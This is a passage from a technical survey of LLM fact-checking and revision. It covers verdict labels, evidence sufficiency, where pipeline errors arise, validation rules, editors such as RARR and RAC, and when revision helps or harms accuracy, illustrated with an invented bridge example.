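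*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for its collection of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The verdict applies when sources disagree or when a claim is true but misleading. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" is misleading if she has only ever run unopposed.

The invented bridge draft needs three of the four:

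| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Velmere Bridge opened in 1931 | Building ended in 1931, and traffic was admitted in 1933 | Refuted |
| Anna Reed designed it | No source names a designer | Not enough information |
| It is 412 metres long | A source gives this length | Supported |
| The Ostrin Bridge is 350 metres long | A source gives this length | Supported |
| Velmere is 15 per cent longer than Ostrin | 412/350 = 1.177 | Refuted |

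A judge can ask whether each passage could be true if the claim were true, and whether it could be true if the claim were false. If both answers are yes, the passage doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The sentence that dates the end of building to 1931 doesn't settle it, because the bridge could have opened that year or later. The sentence about traffic in 1933 refutes the claim, because it cannot be true of a bridge that opened to traffic in 1931. The two dates don't conflict, because they belong to different events. If a newspaper had reported cars crossing in 1931, the sources would conflict, and the judge should report the conflict instead of picking one source.

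The search found no passage about the designer, so that claim is unsupported but not refuted. A source that named someone else as the sole designer would contradict it.

Missing evidence can sometimes count against a claim, but datasets differ on when it does. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", FEVER recommends "not enough information" when the evidence only describes her as Colombian, since she could hold two citizenships. AVeriTeC allows "refuted", because people have written so much about Shakira that a connection to Canada would have turned up. It is more cautious about the claim that Kenya's Covid curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence, since records of an earlier one might not be online. The claim about Reed remains unresolved under either policy, because few people have written about the bridge. A developer has to choose a policy and put it in the judge's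 instructions, or the model will apply its own standard.

AVeriTeC also has rules for claims whose parts are too closely connected to separate. If one part is refuted and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim counts as refuted. A sentence saying Reed designed the bridge that opened in 1931 would therefore be marked "refuted". Without separate verdicts on the designer and the date, a reader might wrongly conclude that Reed was not the designer.

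### Related evidence and sufficient evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that "not enough information" describes a claim paired with a particular set of evidence. The full archive page refutes the claim about the opening year, but a judge that sees only the sentence about building should answer "not enough information".

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a travel page with the wrong opening year would count as sufficient, and the reliability of the source has to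 be judged separately.

Passages that are related to a claim but insufficient to settle it are the hardest to judge, and some models have never learned to recognise them. FEVER's "not enough information" claims came without evidence, so its creators paired them with sentences from a similar page or from anywhere in Wikipedia to train their model. Qiu and colleagues tested another shortcut by training a small classifier on examples in which a fixed "no evidence" marker replaced the missing passage. The classifier recognised every test case of the same kind, but none of 54 cases in which people had confirmed that a related passage was insufficient. It labelled most of those claims as supported. Training on related but insufficient passages raised the share it recognised to 69%.

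*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) introduced a test of whether a model detects that information has been removed from the evidence. Developers can easily copy this test. For example, if they delete the sentence about 1933, the verdict on the bridge's opening should change from "refuted" to "not enough information".

### Tracing an error to its stage

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the judge. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two by recording which evidence reached the judge. Their system has four stages:

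1. **Retrieval** returns up to 40 candidate passages for a query. It can match words, meaning or, in the hybrid version, both.
2. **Search control** decides what to search for and whether to search again.
3. **Selection** picks the evidence packet, the limited set of passages that the judge reads.
4. **Judgement** produces a verdict from the claim and the packet. A program then checks the verdict against four validation rules.

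After search round t, the pool of candidates U and the packet E are:

Uₜ = dedup(Uₜ₋₁ ∪ R(qₜ, S))

Eₜ = select(c, Uₜ; B)

Here R(qₜ, S) is the set of passages that query qₜ retrieves from the store S, dedup removes duplicates, c is the claim, and B is the size limit of eight passages and 16,000 characters. The pool keeps growing, but the system selects a new packet each round, so a new passage can displace one that the judge needed.

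The test used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to mislead checkers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, controlled the searches and judged the claims. The team checked every claim against both a small and a full store of evidence. The small stores contained only gold evidence, the passages that annotators had marked as settling a claim. They held 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. Searching the small stores was almost trivial by design, so most errors there had to come from later stages.

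The simplest search control was a single pass. The gate prompted the model to judge whether the packet was sufficient and allowed up to two more searches. The ledger planned up to three questions and followed up on any left unanswered. The dependency controller used each answer in the next query, which suits claims about, for example, where a company's founder was born. The tool agent, the closest to a ReAct loop, chose its own searches and which passages to read.

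| Search control (hybrid retrieval, except the tool agent) | FEVER, small → full store (%) | FEVER 2.0, small → full store (%) | AVeriTeC, small → full store (%) | Model calls per claim, small stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
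| Dependency controller | 67.0 → not run | 51.6 → not run | 45.0 → not run | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

In the small stores, a single pass retrieved complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More searching could add almost no evidence, and it used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The dependency controller did much worse, partly because it needed a long series of correctly formatted replies. It failed to finish on 58 of the 293 claims, and each failure counted as an error.

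### Right evidence, wrong verdict

The single pass still got 78 claims wrong in the small stores. In 56 of these cases, the judge had complete gold evidence in its packet. The most common error was to answer "not enough information" for a claim that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. This happened with 34 claims, 33 of which had complete evidence in the packet. The judge itself declined to give a decisive verdict on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, the validation rules overturned the verdict it gave.

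The rules are meant to stop the system from asserting anything it can't trace to a passage. They use details the judge must supply with its verdict, such as whether each passage supports or refutes the claim and how confident the judge is. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The table counts these replacements across all 293 claims.

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts replaced | Right verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
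|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as the verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the judge reported that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | The verdict is "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call confirms who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

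The stance rule produced the study's clearest example of a failure after a successful search. A FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The search found the gold sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim and marked the passage as refuting it, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program caught the contradiction because it found no supporting passage for this verdict, but the rule only allowed it to change the verdict to "not enough information".

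The same thing happened to four other claims. In all five cases, taking the verdict from the judge's own passage markings would have given the right answer. A program could take the verdict from the markings or send the contradictory reply back to the judge, but the team tested neither approach in practice.

The attribution rule did the most harm, partly because a simple list of words triggered it. The phrase "had been declared" triggered a review of a claim about when the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County was declared, although the claim quoted nobody. The word "states" triggered a review of "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, because the rule treated the noun as a verb.

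Overall, the rules made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia datasets. On AVeriTeC, they reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a system would get by always answering "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the rules, since a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, because otherwise the rules' mistakes look like excessive caution by the judge.

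A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), contains a similar case. The claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the models tested as single judges correctly refuted the claim. A more elaborate system had one model audit the evidence that others proposed. It abstained because one of its rules required a numerical claim to state the period it covered, and this one didn't.

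### Why the judge abstained

The judge's own 15 abstentions mostly look like disagreements about the standard of proof. For example, FEVER's annotators treated a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge did not. A film can belong to both genres, just as a person can have two citizenships, so the judge's answer is defensible by the logic of FEVER's own guidance on Shakira.

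Four of the AVeriTeC abstentions concerned stories from satirical or fake news sites. The annotators treated that origin as refuting the story, but the judge required evidence about the event itself. In another case, the evidence gave the two counts needed to check a percentage, but the judge failed to divide them. The team sorted these cases with help from the AI model Claude and without an independent check, so the exact categories are tentative.

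To see whether other models behave the same way, the team gave ten judges from eight model families identical packets for all 293 claims. Every judge's final verdicts included "not enough information" for some of the 215 claims marked as supported or refuted, from 17 claims for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 82 for a Nemotron model. Of these 476 verdicts, 391 came from the judges themselves and 85 from the rules. Validation lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven of the ten judges, and eight judges gave contradictory replies like the one about Labor Day. This comparison used an earlier prompt and no attribution rule. The team also didn't check whether each packet contained complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

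Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on more of these claims than the 9-billion-parameter model. In their companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues gave judge models the gold evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion model was right on 186 and the 27-billion model on 156. One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not include the men's names, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the smaller model and the annotators accepted the claim.

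When the larger model did decide, it was right slightly more often than the smaller one (81% against 75%). The team had developed the prompt with the smaller model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage. Joren and colleagues had found a different pattern in models from 2024. The larger ones often answered when the context was insufficient, while the smaller ones often abstained or made things up even when it was sufficient. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how cautious it will be as a judge.

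### What changed with the full collections

With the full stores, single-pass accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Missing evidence doesn't explain the fall on the two Wikipedia datasets. The system made 27 errors on claims with gold evidence in both kinds of store, although complete evidence reached the judge less often with the full store.

Almost all of the loss came from the 65 claims marked "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right with the small stores and 14 with the full one. For 39 of these claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. Wikipedia supplied related pages, and the judge then usually answered "supported" or "refuted". This resembles the gap that Qiu and colleagues found between absent and insufficient evidence. But nobody checked whether these verdicts were justified, so some of the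 labels, rather than the verdicts, may be wrong.

The fall on AVeriTeC has several possible causes. The small stores contained the annotators' concise answers, whereas the full ones contained raw web text. Only 39 of the 99 claims that cited web pages had all of them in the collection, and a single pass retrieved every cited page for just six. Those pages may not have been essential, because other sources can settle a claim.

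More elaborate search didn't recover the loss. Compared with a single pass, the tool agent scored 4 points higher on FEVER, 5.4 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but none of these differences was statistically clear. The team then tested both on 714 Wikipedia claims it had never used before. The agent was right on 54.2% and the single pass on 55.7%, although the agent made almost nine model calls per claim. The agent corrected 75 of the single pass's errors but got 86 claims wrong that the single pass had right. The 95% interval for the difference, from −5.2 to +2.1 points, makes a large gain unlikely for this agent and model. The agent delivered complete evidence for 233 of the 488 claims that had any, compared with 309 for the single pass.

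### Deciding when the evidence doesn't

A judge may also give a decisive verdict without relevant evidence. In the companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the gold evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model still gave decisive verdicts on 43 of 300 claims and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21, often correctly, perhaps from memory or because a passage happened to be relevant. The system with an auditor used a passage mentioning a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its program had confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but not that it was relevant to the claim.

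Models can make a related error when the evidence conflicts, by giving a one-sided verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models the gold evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims marked as conflicting. Mistral Small 4 wrongly chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 for about 30%, and gpt-oss-120b for 48%. The prompt explained the conflicting label in detail, with three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rates rose to 59–64%.

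When Xu asked the models in a separate conversation whether the evidence contained material on both sides, they often identified the conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted each side for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. More searching can't correct such a verdict, because both sides are already in the evidence the model was given. Asking the models to list the evidence on each side before deciding lowered the error rate for three of the four, but it also led them to call some one-sided evidence conflicting. The rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu did not confirm independently.

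### The same request, a different verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues set their model to choose the most likely next word every time, which should make its answers repeatable. They ran the single pass twice. With the small stores, the judge received the same 293 requests both times but changed its verdict on 20. With the full stores, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.0% on FEVER, fell from 57.0% to 51.6% on FEVER 2.0 and rose from 36.0% to 38.0% on AVeriTeC. Other pairs of runs matched perfectly, including two on the 714 new claims. The team suspects that text cached on the server affected the results but did not test this.

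Variation of this size can easily be mistaken for an effect of the search method. In the small stores, 22 verdicts changed between right and wrong with the gate and the ledger together. In 21 of those cases, the judge had received the same request as in the single pass, so the extra searching can't have caused the change. When the team repeated the full-store test without reloading the model between calls, identical requests almost always got the same result. In that test, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, a gain of one to four points that was statistically clear only on FEVER 2.0.

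The study's other limits also make its findings on search tentative. It tested search control with only one small model, and a larger one might plan better and make fewer formatting errors. The team had used all 293 claims while developing the system. It had also read the system's errors on FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC when writing earlier rules, though it switched those rules off for this study. That experience could have affected both the scores and the comparisons, and nobody measured in which direction. The 714 new claims avoid this problem, but they cover only Wikipedia and were used only to compare the single pass with the tool agent. With about 100 claims per dataset, the main test could detect a net change only if it reached roughly eight to twelve verdicts, so it can't rule out smaller gains from better search. A developer who compares two versions of a checker should first run one of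 them twice to see how much the score changes by itself.

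## Revising the draft without damaging what was right

Once the claims have been checked, an editor, usually a language model, still has to correct the wrong ones, deal with the unsupported ones and leave the rest alone. Models asked to rewrite a passage often change more than they need to, and every unneeded change risks making a correct claim wrong. Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how the errors it fixes compare with those it introduces.

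### RARR: search, compare, then edit

*RARR* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) describes a method that later researchers often use as a baseline. An earlier system, EFEC, also combined search with revision, but its developers trained it on single sentences about Wikipedia topics. RARR works on whole passages from any model, and its editor needs no special training because a general language model (PaLM 540B) performs most of the steps using a few examples in its prompt.

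1. **Ask.** The model writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. **Search.** Google returns five pages for each question. A separate model ranks the four-sentence extracts from these pages by relevance, and the system keeps the best one.
3. **Compare.** The model states the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the extract implies, then decides whether they agree.
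4. **Edit.** If they disagree, the model identifies the words that need changing and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage.
5. **Report.** The system attaches up to five extracts, chosen to cover as many of the questions as possible.

The model repeats steps 3 and 4 for each extract in turn, and each edit starts from the result of the previous one.

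The comparison step prevents many needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, the model revised the passage after every extract, whether or not the extract contradicted it. One passage said that ocean currents had brought a species of starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The extract said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for foreign marine species, but the model still changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

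Asking questions also made the searches less one-sided. A search for the statement that California produces the most peaches found an article repeating it. A search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues scored each revision on two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, as judged by human raters. An editor could get a perfect score by replacing the whole passage with a retrieved web page, so the second measure, preservation, penalises unnecessary changes:

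Pres(x, y) = I(x, y) · max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Here x is the original passage and y is the revision. I is 1 if the raters judge that the revision completely keeps the original's intent, and 0 if not. Lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn x into y. A score of 1 means nothing changed.

The researchers compared RARR with EFEC and with the revision step of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. Each cell gives attribution before and after editing, followed by preservation.

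| Editor | Factual answers (%) | Reasoning chains (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3; 10.4 | 24.5 → 51.7; 3.8 | 13.2 → 48.7; 23.7 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4; 21.1 | 15.8 → 27.0; 33.7 | 16.0 → 27.1; 12.0 |
| RARR | 35.4 → 43.4; 83.1 | 24.5 → 31.5; 84.6 | 13.2 → 28.3; 78.1 |

EFEC raised attribution most, but often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. RARR kept the intent of at least 90% of passages, though more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. The comparison favours RARR somewhat, because the other two systems were not designed to preserve long passages. Better revision is possible, since when the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%.

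Two of RARR's mistakes show how a small edit can make a draft false or inconsistent. In one, the draft correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The extract used as evidence came from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and the model replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the dates. In the other, the model correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left in the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR doesn't update statements that depend on the one it has just changed.

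### Revising the bridge draft

The invented draft needs two corrections and a decision about the designer. One possible revision is "The Velmere Bridge opened in 1933. At 412 metres it is 18 per cent longer than the 350-metre Ostrin Bridge." The year comes from the archive page. The percentage is the calculated 17.7, rounded to a whole number as in the draft. Both lengths are unchanged. If either length had needed correcting, the editor would also have had to recalculate the percentage, the step RARR missed with Homer Simpson.

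No source names a designer, so the editor can delete the sentence about Anna Reed or mark it as unsupported. Deleting it makes sense if the text will go straight to readers. A note such as "no source found" is better if a person will review the draft, since they may know where the name came from. Writing that Reed "probably" designed the bridge would be worse than either, because the search found no evidence that she did.

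RARR itself would probably leave the sentence unchanged, because it edits only when an extract contradicts the passage, and no extract would mention a designer. Gao and colleagues list this tendency to keep unsupported claims as a limitation of the method.

A developer who looked only at the preservation score would keep the sentence about Reed, although deleting it gives the better revision. Correcting only the two figures changes two of the draft's 130 characters, for a preservation score of 0.98. Deleting the sentence as well lowers that score to 0.81 but raises attribution from two sentences out of three to two out of two. Gao and colleagues combine the measures with a harmonic mean, which is 0.80 with the sentence and 0.89 without it, assuming that the raters accept the calculation and judge that the intent survived.

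After editing, the agent can split the new text into claims again and check that each is either unchanged or backed by a passage. This would catch a date or name the editor altered by accident.

### Faster editors and more selective ones

RARR took about 40 seconds to edit one statement. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller model to do it in about two. Training an editor requires false statements paired with corrections and evidence. Such examples are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They had GPT-3.5 summarise passages from the web and then insert errors into the summaries, such as wrong dates and swapped names. The small model learned to restore the original summaries using the passages. About 6,000 examples cost roughly $250.

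PURR beat RARR on all three of RARR's tests, with a combined score of 72.2 against 67.2 on factual answers, although these scores came from automatic measures instead of human raters. The researchers also examined 20 factual answers that still had little support after editing. In seven, the questions did not cover part of the passage, and in nine, the search missed the best evidence. The editor caused the problem in only one, so a better editor would have helped little with these answers.

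*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) searches once per answer. It splits the answer into facts, corrects them using the retrieved documents, and rewrites the answer to match. Li and Flanigan compared it with their own runs of RARR and CRITIC, the draft-and-critique loop described earlier. All the systems revised two sets of biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, one written from memory and the other with search results provided.

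| Facts supported by Wikipedia (%) | Draft from memory | Draft with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.9 | 93.4 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 |
| RAC | 88.2 | 93.7 |

RARR slightly improved the weaker drafts but lowered the scores of the better ones by almost eight points. RAC avoided this loss by first checking each fact in the better drafts and correcting only those that the documents contradicted. RAC took 3.9 times as long as writing the draft, while RARR took 70 times as long.

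Checking facts before correcting them can also leave errors in place. Biographies that Llama 2 wrote from memory scored 48.7% before revision. Correcting every fact raised the score to 79.8%, but checking first raised it only to 50.4%, because the check passed so many false facts. Biographies it wrote with search results scored 90.2% before revision. Correcting every fact lowered that score to 81.4%, while checking first raised it to 90.7%.

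Recent systems mostly try to keep edits local. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) checks each fact against its own passage and edits only where the two conflict. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) blanks out the doubtful words in a claim and has a model fill the gaps using retrieved evidence. *MemMend* (2026) provides the clearest comparison. A model answered 451 questions from stored records, and a second step revised the answers. Revising every answer repaired three and damaged 34. A selective version, which revised only 57 answers and made local changes, also repaired three but damaged none. The three repairs could be due to chance, but the drop from 34 damaged answers to none is large.

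### When revision raises accuracy

A short formula explains why the same editor can improve one draft and harm another. Suppose that a share a of the answers is right at the start. Revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share d of the right ones. The wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so repairs add (1 − a)r and damage removes ad:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

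Setting this to zero gives r = a(r + d), so the break-even point is:

a = r / (r + d)

Suppose an editor repairs 30% of wrong answers (r = 0.30) and damages 5% of right ones (d = 0.05). A draft that starts 60% right gains 12 points from repairs and loses 3 to damage, a net gain of 9. A draft that starts 95% right gains only 1.5 points and loses 4.75, a net loss of 3.25. The break-even point is about 86%, so the editor makes any draft that starts above that level worse, even though its repair rate is six times its damage rate.

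Several studies from 2026 report enough data to calculate these rates. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open models reviewed their own answers without tools. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered questions without sources, then revised its answers with five Wikipedia passages in view. In *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used web search to answer questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, then searched again before deciding whether to revise.

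| Revision | Right at start, a (%) | Wrong answers repaired, r (%) | Right answers damaged, d (%) | Break-even (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| Zhang: Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |
| Kashani Motlagh and colleagues: basic search | 47.4 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 73 | +6.3 |
| Kashani Motlagh and colleagues: best search | 47.4 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 80 | +10.4 |
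| Huang and Deng: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 98 | +4.0 |
| *MemMend*: every answer revised | 40.6 | 1.1 | 18.6 | 6 | −6.9 |

The larger Llama model repaired over a third of its errors but still lost accuracy, because its initial accuracy was just above the break-even point, where repairs and damage cancel out. The smaller model damaged almost a fifth of its right answers but gained 25 points, because it had few right answers to lose. In the study by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, better search increased repairs but left damage about the same.

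The break-even point holds only if r and d stay the same as drafts improve, and they may not. For example, the errors left in a good draft may be harder to repair. A developer should therefore measure both rates on drafts like those the system will revise.

The formula also gives a repair and a case of damage equal weight. Zhang allows for a weight λ on damage, which moves the break-even point to r / (r + λd). If damaging a right answer is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, the break-even point in the example falls from 86% to 67%.

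### Rules for accepting a revision

The simplest rule is to keep the draft unless there is a specific reason to change it. One of Zhang's prompts told the model to change the earlier answer only after finding a concrete contradiction. All five prompt wordings compared on yes-or-no questions lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral wording did the least harm, and wordings that pushed the model to switch added more damage than repairs. But caution can also leave errors uncorrected. With the prompt that kept the earlier answer by default, OLMo-3-7B had 533 of 1,319 mathematics answers right both before and after review, with no answers repaired or damaged.

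A second kind of rule, called a gate, determines whether to attempt a revision at all. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the gate. But on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Developers should therefore compare a gate with both always keeping the draft and always revising it, because a gate that beats only the first may be blocking useful revisions.

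Zhang also recorded which of the three policies each combination of model and task would use. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than leaving the answers alone. The results for the gates are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every combination that the training and test examples were separate.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a gate to decide whether to keep or revise a draft, using about 135,000 examples for which they knew the result of both choices. The gate read the question, the draft and the retrieved passages. On 25,870 new questions, it beat revising every draft by 1.1 to 1.3 points. It allowed at least 94% of the revisions that repaired a draft, but also 38–46% of those that damaged one. Most of its benefit depended on the passages, since the gain fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers hid them or swapped in passages for another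 question.

The damage it missed often came from passages on the right topic. For example, a draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The top passage included this fact but also mentioned his later marriage to Anne of Cleves, and the revision replaced Anne Boleyn with Anne of Cleves.

For these short answers, the researchers had the model write a fresh answer from the same passages without seeing the draft, and trained a system to choose between the draft and the fresh answer. This was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and its revision, and over four points more accurate on average with another model, OLMo 3 7B. Adding the revision as a third choice brought no significant gain. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate than its revisions on average, but they were right on more of the questions that the draft had got wrong.

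Replacing a long draft with a fresh one would discard all its verified sentences. An agent could still rewrite single claims from scratch, an approach similar to the neutral questions suggested earlier for searching.

A third kind of rule tests the revision after the model has proposed it. Huang and Deng had the model reply "KEEP" or "REVISE" and, for a revision, quote a piece of evidence. Software then rejected the new answer for any of six reasons:

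- It was empty or the same as the draft.
- It answered a yes-or-no question with anything else.
- It gave a long phrase where the question called for a name.
- It gave no date or number where the question called for one.
- The model had quoted no evidence.
- The answer and the quoted evidence had too few words or figures in common.

Across 4,326 questions, the system made 180 repairs and damaged eight right answers. It is unclear how much the six rules contributed to this. In a separate test on 300 HotpotQA questions, removing them lowered Claude's score from 76.0% to 74.7% but raised GPT-5's from 71.7% to 72.0%, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

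The rules do not check whether the quoted evidence concerns the right event. For example, one question was when a Colombian municipality was founded. The draft gave the right year, 1920, but the model changed it to 1958 after reading about the town's later establishment as a municipality. Similarly, if a draft about the bridge correctly gave 1933 as the opening year, a model could read that building ended in 1931 and change the date to that year. The software would accept the change because "1931" appears in the quotation. A useful extra rule would check whether the quotation answers the exact question behind the claim.

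### When a model sees its own earlier mistake

A model revising its own draft has both its earlier answer and the evidence in its context. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) measured how much that answer interferes. They tested four open models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, which come with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered every question without access to the documents. If it gave a wrong answer, the researchers later put that answer back into the conversation.

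The researchers presented the earlier answer as the model's own uncertain guess, as its own plain statement, or as something the user said they were certain of and asked the model to confirm. The prompts included either no evidence, related passages without the answer, or passages from the relevant documents that contained the right answer. The models had no search tool in this part of the study. After the researchers excluded unsuitable questions, 1,843 model-question pairs remained, covering 709 different questions.

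The table covers questions for which the passages contained the right answer. "Lost" counts questions that the model answered correctly with the passages alone, but answered incorrectly or didn't answer when it also saw its earlier answer. "Gained" counts the reverse.

| Model | Questions | Lost, confident statement | Gained, confident statement | Net change, confident statement (points) | Net change, user insists (points) |
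|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 523 | 102 | 18 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17 | 7 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 542 | 7 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 285 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Three of the models almost always corrected themselves when their own earlier answer was the only pressure, but Nemotron often did not. With the passages alone, it was right on 73.2% of its questions, and adding its earlier confident answer lowered this to 57.2%. It usually went wrong by repeating the earlier answer, which it did in 27.5% of cases when that answer was worded as a confident statement and 7.5% when it was worded as an uncertain guess.

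gpt-oss failed differently when the user insisted. It declined to answer 34 of the questions it had got right with the passages alone, and repeated the wrong answer for 19 others. The insisting version changed both the speaker and the wording, so some of these refusals may have been reactions to the request for confirmation.

The earlier answer had much more influence if the passages didn't contain the correct one. When the passages were related but uninformative and the earlier answer was stated confidently, about 82% of the four models' definite answers repeated the mistake. Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when it was given only such passages. When it was also given its earlier answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of them. So a model that would otherwise decline to name the designer may keep Anna Reed's name because it is already in the draft.

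In a small companion test, telling a model to treat the earlier answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence gave mixed results. For Nemotron, repeated answers fell from 12 to 10 out of 72, but right answers also fell, from 31 to 29, and refusals rose from 2 to 13.

### Following an error through a live search

Pagadala and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool. Each search listed five pages with short previews, and the agent could open a page to read more. After 20 rounds of tool use, the software prompted the agent for a final answer. In tests on 100 questions where the agent could see a wrong earlier guess, listing 20 results instead of five raised the share of decisive documents found by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from −5 to +6.

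The team then intervened at later stages, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one test, they put a page containing the right answer at the top of the first search results. Both agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of their runs (38% or 46% for Nemotron and 36% or 40% for Qwen3.5, depending on whether the earlier wrong guess was present). Accuracy still rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5. Nemotron's gain of 10 points could be due to chance.

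In another test, the researchers put a passage directly into the agent's context before it began. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral one. The test used few questions, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, and Nemotron's could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 points.

Nemotron's gain was smaller largely because it often failed to finish. In 19 of the 51 runs where it had the decisive passage from the start, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were right. With the same questions and passages but no search tool, it was right 89% of the time.

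These experiments suggest a set of tests for a checking agent. The tests start with a collection of claims that the agent's own model got wrong, each paired with a passage that settles it.

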